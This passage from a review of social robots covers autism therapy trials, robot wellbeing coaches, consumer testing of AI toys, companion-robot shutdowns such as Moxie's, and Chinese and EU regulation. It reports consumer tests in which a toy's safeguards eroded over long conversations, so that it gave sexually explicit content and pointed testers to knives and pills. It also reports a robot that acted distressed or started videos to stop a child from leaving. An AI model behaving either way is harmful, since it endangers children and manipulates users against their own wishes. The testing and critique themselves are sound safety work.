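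These systems tracked skill and attention, which are poor guides to values. A girl who looks away from the screen may be tired, thinking or bored with the game, and the software would classify all three as disengagement. At the end of each session, Kiwi asked open-ended questions about the child's day, but the formulas that chose its levels and hints did not use the answers. If a child had said that she loved drawing and hated being timed, the next day's games would have been the same. Scassellati and colleagues call for robots that take account of children's needs and preferences as well as their performance.

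Some needs, such as those arising from sensory sensitivity, are easier to design for than values. One child in Scassellati's study was so sensitive to light that the team set up the robot in a dimmed room. Chevalier, Ghiglino and colleagues screened 34 autistic children for sensory sensitivity before training them with the small robot Cozmo, and argue that robots should adapt to such sensitivity. A child who can't explain why a noise is unbearable would benefit if the robot were set to be quiet.

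### What the randomised trials found

DREAM, the largest European effort, compared robot-assisted therapy with standard treatment in two randomised trials. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026). In the second, 63 slightly older children had five sessions with a simpler set-up that could work in a school or home. Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that robot-assisted therapy did as well as conventional therapy on imitation, joint attention and turn-taking, and that children were more engaged with the robot. A human therapist supervised the robot.

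This is better evidence than the home studies offer, because the researchers assigned children to treatments at random. But a trial this small is weak evidence that the robot works "as well as" the other treatment. If the researchers split the 69 children evenly, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting a moderate difference (Cohen's d of 0.5), so it could easily miss an advantage of that size for either treatment. Five sessions may also be too few for either treatment to do much, which would make the two look equally good. The case for the robot then rests on engagement, which is worth having if a child would otherwise dread the sessions. The robot wouldn't save much of a therapist's time as long as the therapist has to be there.

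A Dutch trial tested what a robot adds to a therapy that already follows the child's interests. In *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism*, van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned children aged three to eight to pivotal response treatment, the same treatment with a NAO robot, or usual care. Seventy-three children started treatment. In pivotal response treatment, the therapist lets the child choose an activity, waits for the child to communicate, and rewards any good attempt with what the child wanted. In the robot group, the therapist controlled NAO for the first 15 minutes of each 45-minute session with the child and a parent. The table gives the share of children who improved by the researchers' criteria.

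| Who judged, and what | When | Therapy alone | Therapy with NAO | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parents, social skills | End of treatment | 13% | 28% | 18% |
| Parents, social skills | 12 weeks later | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| Teachers, social skills | End of treatment | 13% | 43% | 18% |
| Teachers, social skills | 12 weeks later | 17% | 37% | 22% |
| Clinicians, overall functioning | End of treatment | 44% | 67% | 36% |
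| Clinicians, overall functioning | 12 weeks later | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| Clinicians, severity of autism | End of treatment | 14% | 64% | 22% |

The groups differed significantly in only two of these rows, the parents' later ratings and the clinicians' ratings of severity. Parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, but the clinicians didn't. The robot group did better in every row, so the trial may have been too small to confirm a real benefit.

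The children in the robot group may instead have done well because their therapist was good at her job. Only one therapist learned to control NAO, and she was also one of the paper's two first authors. Yet parents in the robot group were worse at using the therapy's techniques than parents in the group without a robot, perhaps because they had spent a third of each session watching instead of practising. To separate the robot's effect from the therapist's, several therapists would each have to treat some children with NAO and some without.

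Pooling the trials hasn't settled whether robots improve autistic children's social skills. Kim and Jeon found five randomised trials of social and communication skills in autistic children, with 151 participants. The average effect was 0.45 in the robots' favour, but the confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.42, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Their review covers trials published up to 2024, so it leaves out the two DREAM trials. A separate analysis of seven trials found a significant improvement of 0.35 in social functioning. The best guess is that robots help modestly on average, but some children won't benefit. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a small trial in which some toddlers got better at following the robot's cues and others got worse.

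Children in hospital usually meet a robot for a few minutes, during a procedure they would rather avoid. Kim and Jeon report a trial in which a robot modestly reduced children's visible distress while staff inserted a drip (0.37). In another, a stress hormone in the saliva fell so much more in the group with NAO (2.36) that the study needs repeating before anyone relies on it. But after a stressful task, healthy children who were then given a robot lost more of their good mood than those who weren't. A frightened child usually wants to leave, so the robot's purpose during a procedure can't be to do what the child wants. It can only make the procedure easier to bear, though the child could still choose whether to hear a joke, squeeze the robot's hand or have it keep quiet.

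### Whose idea of improvement

Most of these studies assume that an autistic child is better off behaving more like other children. *The DREAM Dataset* describes therapies that teach children "appropriate social and communication skills". Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a boy spent about 15 minutes with a NAO robot. The researchers who ran it saw it as a benefit of the robot that he could "dampen his autistic traits". He also made more eye contact with the robot than he usually did with his teacher.

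Many autistic adults object that such goals serve other people. A boy who doesn't look at his teacher may still be listening, and looking at her may make listening harder. HealthDay's *Kids With Autism Learn, Grow With the 'Social Robot'* (2018) quotes the mother of a boy in Scassellati's study, who says his dealings with people he wasn't close to had been "a little awkward at times". He may have found them awkward too, but if only the other people did, the robot was training him for their comfort.

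The autistic sociologist Damian Milton made the objection more general in 2012. He argued that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, both sides contribute to the failure, and he called this the double empathy problem. On that view, a programme that trains only the autistic child leaves all the work to the child. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a related idea in 2020 by having people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic adults did as well as chains of non-autistic adults, and mixed chains did worse. Her team's larger study in 2025 found that all three kinds did equally well. The later result weakens the claim that the two groups have trouble understanding each other, but it doesn't support the idea that autistic people communicate badly either.

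Hiding autistic traits may also do harm. In a 2017 study by Laura Hull and colleagues, autistic adults described hiding their traits in company as exhausting, and some felt that it made them lose track of who they were. The study can't show that half an hour a day with a robot does the same to a seven-year-old, because the participants were adults looking back on years of effort. But therapists who count hidden traits as success would be unlikely to notice such harm if it occurred.

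Clinicians reply that some of these skills matter to the child. Scassellati and colleagues call joint attention a foundation for later abilities such as taking another person's perspective. A child who never notices what others are looking at will miss much of what they could teach him. The Dutch therapists also taught children to ask for help and to protest, which are useful mainly to the child. Feinberg's argument for an open future supports teaching such skills because they give the child more ways to get what he wants, now and as an adult.

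Both sides have a point, because the trials combine very different goals. There is a strong case for teaching a child to say "stop" or "help me", whatever one thinks of autism, but a much weaker one for teaching eye contact unless the child wants to learn it, perhaps for future job interviews. Byford reports that the DREAM researchers consulted parents, teachers and children about the design of their trials. That is a good start, but a child can help design a trial without having any say in the therapy's goals. A ten-year-old could tell a robot whether he would rather practise joining a game, ending a conversation or asking politely to be left alone, and the robot could teach him that.

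### Robot coaches for students and employees

Researchers have mostly tested mental health robots for adults on people who weren't patients. In 2024, Mina Kian and colleagues at the University of Southern California published a study of 38 university students. A robot running an LLM guided some of them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them anxious or low. Others used a chatbot running the same LLM, or ordinary worksheets. Each student was meant to do an exercise every day for 15 days.

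Psychological distress fell significantly in the robot and worksheet groups but not in the chatbot group. Students' anxiety also fell right after a session more often with the robot than with the chatbot or worksheets. The robot and chatbot used the same language model, so these differences suggest that a physical body may help. But with about 13 students in each group, a significant change in one group and not in another can easily be due to chance. The robot also had no clear advantage over the worksheets across the two weeks.

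A study this small also can't establish safety. Even if nothing had gone wrong for any of the 13 or so students with a robot, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as one user in five. The hardest test for a therapy robot is how it responds when someone says they want to die, which will rarely happen in a study of students who are mostly coping. A robot for patients would need to alert a person who could respond at once, and patients would need to know beforehand that it would do this.

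Other robot coaches have used exercises from positive psychology, such as recalling things to be grateful for. Sooyeon Jeong and colleagues put a Jibo in the rooms of 35 students. The students' mood and well-being improved, but the study had no control group. At a technology company, Micol Spitale and colleagues gave 26 employees a weekly exercise for four weeks with either a QTrobot or Misty, a smaller, toy-like robot. The employees felt more connected to Misty. This helps in choosing between the two robots, but it doesn't show that either worked better than no coach.

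Spitale's team later tested an LLM-based coach with 17 people at a workplace, again for four weeks. The coach adapted to each person's facial expression and how long they spoke. Participants felt heard, and their well-being improved. Yet someone can look cheerful and talk at length about a job that is making them miserable. An employer who pays for the coach may prefer a calmer employee to one who realises they want to leave, so it matters whether the coach would help an employee reach that conclusion.

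### When patients want to avoid their treatment

Following patients' wishes can keep them ill, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with healthy students. Suppose a man with social anxiety has to phone his dentist and asks his robot to put off the call. The robot agrees, and he feels better at once, but the relief makes him more likely to put it off again tomorrow. He also never learns that the receptionist would have been pleasant. After two weeks, the robot could predict his refusals very accurately, but he would be more afraid of the phone than before.

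Therapists break this cycle with exposure, in which patients face what they fear in manageable steps until they learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen, or that they can cope with it. The man might begin by calling a recorded message, then ring a shop to ask about its opening hours, and then ring the dentist. A wrong answer in one of Scassellati's games means that the task is too hard, but anxiety during exposure is often a sign that the task is the right one. It would therefore be a mistake for a robot to copy the rule from those games and make the next step easier whenever he struggled, because that would teach him to avoid things.

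His values can still shape nearly everything about the treatment. If he cares most about seeing his grandchildren, he could practise by phoning them at a noisy birthday party instead of ringing strangers. He could rank the steps himself and choose how the robot encourages him. He should also decide, with his therapist on a calm day, whether to keep going when he is anxious. If he later says "not today", the robot could remind him of that decision and offer a smaller step.

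That agreement shouldn't bind him if he changes his mind about the treatment itself. A man who has the capacity to decide may reasonably choose to live with his fear of the telephone. Neither the robot nor a therapist can easily tell from a single refusal whether he has made that choice or is having a bad morning. The robot should stop the exercise when he tells it to and, with his permission, let the therapist know so that someone can ask him about it. It shouldn't treat silence, or a smile at its jokes, as consent to continue.

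An adult has usually agreed on the child's behalf, which makes the child's own "no" more important. The Dutch therapists rewarded children for protesting, and the natural reward for a protest is to stop what the child is protesting against. If a robot teaches a boy to say "I don't want to" but continues the game when he says it, he will learn that saying it doesn't work.

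## Product tests, incidents and service shutdowns

In the autism trials, a therapist usually sat near the robot and could stop the session when a child had had enough. A family that buys a talking toy has no such supervision, and the company that sold it can change it or switch it off. The evidence about these products comes mostly from consumer groups, journalists and owners. It can show that a harm is possible, and often how it happens, but not reliably how common it is.

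### Three talking toys

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys to test for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. One couldn't stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio (unrelated to the AI model called Grok); Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy. All three use commercial language models. Curio markets Grok for children as young as three.

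Adults did all the testing. They asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also told the toys they were leaving, read the privacy policies and tried the parental controls.

| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous objects it helped testers find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
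| Adult topics in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Couldn't hold a long conversation | Became sexually explicit |
| When the tester wanted to leave | Sometimes suggested another game | Sometimes objected or played a video | Said goodbye |
| When it records | Whenever it is on | After it hears its name | While someone presses its paw |
| What parents can see | Full transcripts | A summary of use | Nothing |

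In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided adult topics, but Kumma's safeguards failed as conversations went on. Once a tester had mentioned one sexual topic, the bear explained it in detail and brought up others. It was running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask what their testers asked. But if a toy introduces explicit topics itself, a child may start such a conversation just by repeating one word picked up at school.

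Miko 3's safeguards didn't wear down over long conversations, partly because it retained so little of what was said. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. A robot with so little memory also can't learn what a child cares about. Grok kept to its limits in long conversations, so a robot that can follow a conversation doesn't have to become less safe, but makers need to test it in conversations lasting an hour as well as a minute.

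Kumma, the least safe toy in conversation, most readily let the tester go. When a tester asked Miko 3 "Can I go now?", it put on a frightened face, shook its body and suggested another activity. Asked how it would feel if the tester left, it answered that it "would feel very sad". When testers said they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had designed this to keep children playing. Either way, a robot should let a child go when she says she wants to see her friends, because she has told it something about what she values.

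Some of the parental controls didn't work. One tester paid for a Miko subscription and set a limit of 30 minutes a day, but the limit applied only to part of the phone app and didn't stop the robot. The app also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for over an hour, so a parent who relied on it would underestimate their child's use. Kumma let parents enter information about their child, but this had no apparent effect on what it said.

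The privacy problems also differed from toy to toy. Grok surprised the testers by joining a conversation they were having nearby. Curio says it deletes the audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days, and it names four other companies that may receive children's data. Miko's policy allows it to keep biometric data, such as face scans, for up to three years. Kumma's button gives a child the most control over recording. However, the testers could find no policy on what FoloToy does with the data, and the bear started talking without asking for a parent's consent.

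### Repairs, new failures and headlines

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the PIRG report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear for a time. The National (2025) reported that the company changed the bear after an internal safety audit. By the following month it was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer discussed the sexual topics or explained how to light matches. FoloToy could presumably have made the same changes before selling the bear.

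Other AI toys still had safety problems after one was fixed. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven more toys, published in November 2026. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. Their safeguards also became less reliable as the conversations continued. More than 1,500 companies make AI toys in China alone, so tests of seven products can't show what share of all AI toys is unsafe.

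Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that NBC News found another toy, a plush cat, would describe historical atrocities in graphic detail. In early December, Amazon removed most AI chatbot toys for children from its American site. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports that brands now need Amazon's advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The removed brands include Miko and Curio, whose toys had mostly refused to discuss adult topics in 2025, so a toy's removal doesn't show that it failed a test. AI companions marketed to adults stayed on sale.

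The press coverage made these results sound like injuries. Tangermann's headline referred to "incidents", and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) went further with "accidents". But PIRG's findings came from adults who were deliberately looking for faults. That is a sensible way to find out what a toy can do before a child does, but it isn't evidence that any child heard those answers. Several organisations also had reason to claim credit for Amazon's decision. The campaign group Fairplay linked it to a letter the group had organised, and an Atlanta television station ran the story as WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026). News outlets also don't report on toys that refuse to discuss subjects such as knives.

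### Young children and misread feelings

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched a small group of children aged three to five play with Gabbo, an AI soft toy without a screen, made by Curio. The year-long project also included an online survey and focus groups of early-years educators, according to Christ's College, Cambridge.

Dezeen (2026) reports that Gabbo often interfered with pretend play and play with other people. It also responded badly when children expressed feelings, in one case after a five-year-old told it "I love you". These failures are harder to filter out than explicit answers because they contain no forbidden words. A safeguard could make them worse. Curio's Grok often answered awkward questions by saying it wasn't sure and changing the subject, which is a good response to a question about knives but a poor one to a child who has just said she is sad.

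The study included too few children to show how often the toy Gabbo misread feelings or whether this harmed them. According to DESIblitz, the team found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide, none focused directly on toddlers. A child who gets a strange answer may laugh, try again or go to a parent. To learn whether such answers matter, researchers would have to follow children who kept the toy for months.

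### The end of Moxie

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, with a soft blue body, large green eyes and the voice of a boy about eight years old. The American company Embodied sold it to help children practise taking turns, making eye contact and managing their feelings. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. In December 2024, Embodied told these families that Moxie would probably stop working within days.

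The software behind Moxie's conversations ran on Embodied's servers rather than on the robot itself. Each question a child asks such a robot uses computing time that the company has to pay for, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Embodied had been counting on new funding, but its lead investor withdrew at the last minute. Toys usually still work after their maker goes bankrupt, but Embodied's bankruptcy threatened to stop every Moxie at about the same time, including those that families had only just bought.

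Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that none of Moxie's interactive or learning functions would work offline. The company couldn't offer refunds, but if it found a buyer, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied promised to delete the personal data it held unless a buyer took over the company, in which case the buyer would get the data. It described even this short notice as a courtesy, because its terms of service let it end the service without any.

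Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents tell their children about the shutdown, written as if from the Global Robotics Lab, the fictional laboratory where Moxie was supposedly made. Keeping up the story may have been kind to a six-year-old, but it left parents to decide whether to explain that the laboratory didn't exist and that the company that made Moxie had run out of money. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's messages and owners' online reactions in *Rip Moxie*. They concluded that Embodied had no structured way to help families through the last conversations, so the emotional and technical work fell to parents.

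In videos that parents posted, some children sob and beg someone to save their friend, the robot Moxie. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes a girl in tears whose parent tells her to play with Moxie as much as she can while it still works. An expert interviewed in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* warned that any break in routine is a great strain for autistic people, and that giving an autistic child a different robot wouldn't help. The expert made this prediction before anyone could have followed these children for long.

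The videos are good evidence that losing a robot can badly distress a child, but very weak evidence of how often it does. When Yang and colleagues searched three social media sites in August 2025, they got 280 results, of which only 11 were separate videos about the shutdown. They chose four that showed distress and edited them into a four-minute film for a survey. Other researchers or journalists who use the same videos will tend to make similar choices. Parents are also more likely to film a sobbing child than one who isn't upset, and the videos don't show how the child feels a month later.

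Yang and colleagues showed their film to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. They most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly divided on whether a robot's service should have to continue after its maker closes. That much opposition is striking, since they had just watched four minutes of unhappy children. Opponents mentioned business realities and the danger of encouraging unhealthy dependence.

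One participant suggested that a robot's basic functions shouldn't need the company's servers. Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce its cloud services locally, but in January 2025 it released OpenMoxie, software that runs the robot from the owner's home. According to Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release*, owners had to install a final update and set up the software themselves, and the servers would close by 30 January. The company offered no technical support, referred questions to an online forum, and did not guarantee that the software was secure.

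Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie damage control. That seems slightly harsh, because it did let some families keep using their robot. But it mainly helped parents who were confident with computers and heard about it in time. A company could build and test such software before selling its first robot, while it still has staff to answer questions. If the robot adapts to its user, the family should also be able to keep what it has learned about them. Otherwise, a restored robot may look the same but have lost everything it learned about the child.

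### Jibo and other goodbyes

When Moxie went on sale, Ackerman noted in *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* that poor sales had already led several makers of home robots to close. One of them made Jibo, the tabletop robot that Scassellati and colleagues adapted for autistic children. In 2019, Jibo itself told owners that its servers would soon shut down.

The news agency AP used Christal White, a 42-year-old Texan who had owned a Jibo for more than two years, as an example of someone saddened by a robot's "death". Yet Jibo had begun to annoy her by interrupting her conference calls, and she and her husband were talking about moving it to another room. Yang and colleagues describe other owners who mourned Jibo online while fully accepting that it was a machine. Telling people honestly what a robot is therefore won't always spare them grief when they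 lose it.

People can associate a robot's movements with death even when they have no bond with it. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants watched an industrial robot gesture as it turned off, and many of their interpretations were highly negative and related to death. The researchers interviewed them immediately afterwards, so the feeling may have passed within minutes. Still, a maker could easily design a care robot to switch off more calmly, which would matter to a resident who sees it happen every evening.

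*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that the end of a service is unlike most deaths because it comes without illness or gradual separation and affects every user at once. Other people may also not take users' grief seriously. The paper describes such endings as unannounced and without hope of reunion, but Moxie's owners had a short warning, and some got their robot back.

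The hope that a companion will return can itself cause problems. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed online communities of people who had lost AI companions, or whose companions had changed after an update. Those who thought the change could be undone tended to get stuck trying to repair it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. These people used chatbots and chose to write about their loss, so they may differ from a seven-year-old with a robot. If the pattern holds for children, a parent should probably get OpenMoxie working before promising that Moxie will come back.

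Families who can decide when to retire a robot may choose to keep it. Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study of 19 families with a robot that helped children to read. Eighteen families kept the robot after the children had outgrown it. They continued to charge it, displayed it and included it in new household routines. A robot that still works without its maker lets a child lose interest slowly, as she would with a teddy bear.

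### When the user is older

PIRG, NBC and the Cambridge team tested products for children, but the same faults could do more harm in an older person's home. If a robot's server closed, someone like Dena Divelbiss, who manages ten medications with a robot's help, would lose her reminders as well as her companion. A robot that records whenever it is on, as Grok does, would record visiting nurses and neighbours as well as its owner. A robot that looks frightened when its user tries to leave may distress an adult with dementia as easily as a child.

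A lack of viral videos would be poor evidence that older people cope well with losing a robot. In care homes, staff and researchers were there to notice when the loss distressed a resident, but an older woman who lives alone may have nobody to film her reaction or see that she has stopped taking her pills.

Manufacturers are also making more ambitious companion robots for adults. The Chinese company UBTech had more than 13,000 advance orders for a line of lifelike humanoids, which it markets for "emotional companionship", according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). To count the harms among people who live with such robots, someone would need a list of owners and would have to contact all of them, including those who never complain. Public agencies that hand out thousands of care robots already have such lists. They could ask every recipient what the robot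 got wrong, whether it was hard to turn off, and what happened when it broke or was returned.

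## Laws, standards and supervision in care settings

A public agency that hands out robots can ask every recipient what went wrong, but it usually takes a law to make the manufacturer fix it. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that reach a care robot with chatbots, machinery, toys or medical devices in mind. Few of them deal with how a robot adapts to its user, so much of the protection still depends on the nurses, relatives and therapists around it. In early December 2026, the main rules stood as follows:

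| Rule | Status | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: rules on human-like AI services | In force since 15 July 2026 | Services that offer the public ongoing emotional interaction |
| China: ethical guidelines on intelligent robots | Issued on 30 November 2026 | Research and development |
| China: mandatory ethics standard for humanoids | Not yet written; the plan to write it is open for comment until 9 December | Humanoid robots in close contact with people |
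| EU: bans on exploiting vulnerability and on some emotion recognition | In force since February 2025 | AI systems, including those in robots |
| EU: duty to disclose AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | AI that interacts directly with people |
| EU: rules for high-risk AI | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Listed uses, and AI in regulated products |
| EU: new machinery rules | Apply from January 2027 | Machines with moving parts, with exceptions |
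| EU: new toy rules | Apply from August 2030 | Toys for children under 14 |
| New York and California: companion laws | In force since November 2025 and January 2026 | AI that sustains a relationship with its user |

### China's rules on attachment

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional bonds with machines. The science ministry's new guidelines single out robots for children, older people and disabled people, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026). Developers of these robots should carry out a special risk assessment and guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. If a robot offers long-term company, they should also assess whether users will find it hard to leave, and build in ways to end both a conversation and the relationship. They may not design a robot to prolong use or strengthen attachment.

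An inspector could check compliance with that last rule by looking at what a company rewards its software for, even though researchers can't yet measure attachment to robots well. The makers of ElliQ, for instance, judge trust by how often and how deeply users talk to it. The rule would presumably let them use those figures to find out whether the robot works, but it wouldn't let them train the software to increase them. However, a company could still produce attachment by rewarding something that sounds harmless, such as user satisfaction.

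The guidelines also cover robots that keep learning. Developers should define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a human must confirm one. After a major update, a gain in autonomy or a move to a new setting, they should repeat the risk assessment, and if necessary the ethics review, and keep a record, according to 刘 (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*. Gradual change is harder to handle. A robot could hardly adapt if every adjustment to one person's user model required a new assessment, but many small adjustments without one could add up to a robot that nobody has assessed. A sensible reading of the guidelines would let the robot adjust freely within limits agreed beforehand and require confirmation when it reaches them.

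Two days later, the industry ministry announced plans to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that the standard would require a humanoid to keep indicating that it is a robot while it is on, limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and give users a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. A scrapped robot's data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery. Stan (2026) adds in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, so companies that sell humanoids will help decide how much companionship is excessive.

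The public can comment on the plan for nine humanoid standards until 9 December, but the clauses are not yet finished. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives each standard an 18-month schedule, so the ethics standard would be due in mid-2028. A separate draft, on which comments closed in September, proposes at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that this draft defines humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like form that can autonomously perform complex tasks. If the ethics standard uses the same definition, it will not cover robotic seals, tabletop companions and probably talking dolls, which are the robots that older people and children actually have.

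"Emotional mode" will also be difficult to define. A humanoid that fetches laundry could stop telling its owner that it missed her and still be useful. Paro, a robotic seal, only responds to affection, so turning off its emotional mode would leave it with no function. Someone must decide who may use the control. A daughter embarrassed by her mother's attachment to the robot could switch the mode off, and the mother might think the robot no longer liked her.

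### The rules that already bind Chinese companions

Five Chinese ministries and agencies have regulated AI services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules apply to services delivered through text, audio, video "or other formats", which seems broad enough to include a robot's conversation. They exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service and education. A robot that only teaches arithmetic is therefore probably exempt, but it may not be if it also asks a child about her day and remembers the answer.

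Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companions to children under 14. Parents must be able to see a summary of use and receive safety alerts. Providers must also let any user leave easily, and may not try to keep someone who has asked to go. A robot that looked frightened or started a video when a child said goodbye, as Miko 3 sometimes did in American tests, would appear to break that rule. Before closing a service, providers must give users notice where they can. Moxie's makers gave a few days' notice, so a rule like this might not have helped its owners much.

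The rules are less strict for older people. Providers must give guidance on healthy use, display safety warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. A draft published in December 2025 would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, but the final ban on virtual relatives protects only minors. Some family carers of people with dementia want a robot to speak in the carer's voice, and the final text seems to allow this, though the person with dementia might not agree to it.

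董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules use too narrow a criterion for vulnerability and should also consider mental condition. For example, a healthy 75-year-old who runs her own business gets the extra protection for older people, while a 52-year-old man with early-onset Alzheimer's disease may not. But a provider can check a date of birth much more easily than a mental condition, and requiring it to identify everyone with dementia would give it an excuse to analyse all its users' conversations for signs of illness.

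Companies must report a safety assessment to the authorities before launch, after significant technical changes, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines for serious violations range from about $1,500 to $15,000, or up to about $30,000 if they harm people's lives or health. These fines are very small for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service, which would matter far more.

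In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, point out that a lifelike companion robot for older people falls under several sets of rules, none of which covers it completely. Such a robot may also need an outside expert review under China's AI ethics rules, in force since April 2026, because it can strongly affect people's emotions. The lawyers expect users who know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent on it. That is doubtful, given that the Dutch children who stopped believing a robot had feelings still felt almost as close to it as other children did.

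### What European law covers

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, bans nine practices outright, including harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities (European Commission, *AI Act*). This ban covers vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. The ban might also cover a robot that used a woman's loneliness to sell her expensive supplements. It probably wouldn't cover a robot that acted upset until she stayed for another chat, because significant harm from any single evening would be hard to show.

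Another ban covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies to software that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The Commission's guidelines give inferring pupils' attention as an example, so a classroom robot that watched children's faces for boredom would risk breaking the ban, even if it were used only to make the lesson more interesting. In a care home, the ban protects nurses because they are at work, but it doesn't protect residents. Software that infers emotions from a resident's face will instead count as high-risk, so its maker will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight.

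Those high-risk rules have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including emotion recognition, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). This is partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only postponed the problem. Residents whose robots read emotions from their faces will go without these protections for at least another year.

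Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI was not postponed. Companies don't have to disclose this when it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it may be with a plastic robot that has a tablet on its chest. But under the law's preamble, they should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, so the maker of a care robot shouldn't assume that a resident will recognise AI as easily as a visitor would. The duty covers only the fact that the robot is AI, so it doesn't require companies to correct a resident's belief that the robot is fond of her.

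Older product laws add other protections, depending on what the robot is for:

- **Machinery.** From 20 January 2027, designers of machines that work alongside people must address psychological stress from the interaction as well as collisions. Safety software that makes decisions must keep a record of them for a year. Some home robots may escape these rules as household appliances or information technology.
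- **Toys.** Under the regulation that applies from August 2030, makers must consider a toy's effects on children's mental health. A child who gets a talking toy this Christmas will be four years older by then.
- **Medical devices.** These rules apply if the maker intends the robot to diagnose, monitor or treat a condition. A robot sold to treat depression needs clinical evidence, but the same robot sold as good company may not.
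- **Other consumer products.** Since December 2024, companies have had to consider children, older people and disabled people when they assess a product's safety, along with any ability of the product to learn. This probably catches many of the home companions that the other rules miss.

A revised product liability law applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm, so a family could in principle sue over a robot that made someone ill. The family would still have to show that the robot was defective and caused the illness, which is difficult if the person was already lonely or depressed.

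Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks this whole framework fits companion AI badly. The abstract of Wu's article, in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), describes three mismatches. European law protects individual rights, while the harm may lie in the relationship itself. It treats vulnerability as something a person has from the start, although people can become vulnerable by using the product. It also regulates products at particular moments, while a companion is present continuously. Wu proposes a "relational duty of care", which would arise when a user is in serious need and fall mainly on the company operating the application.

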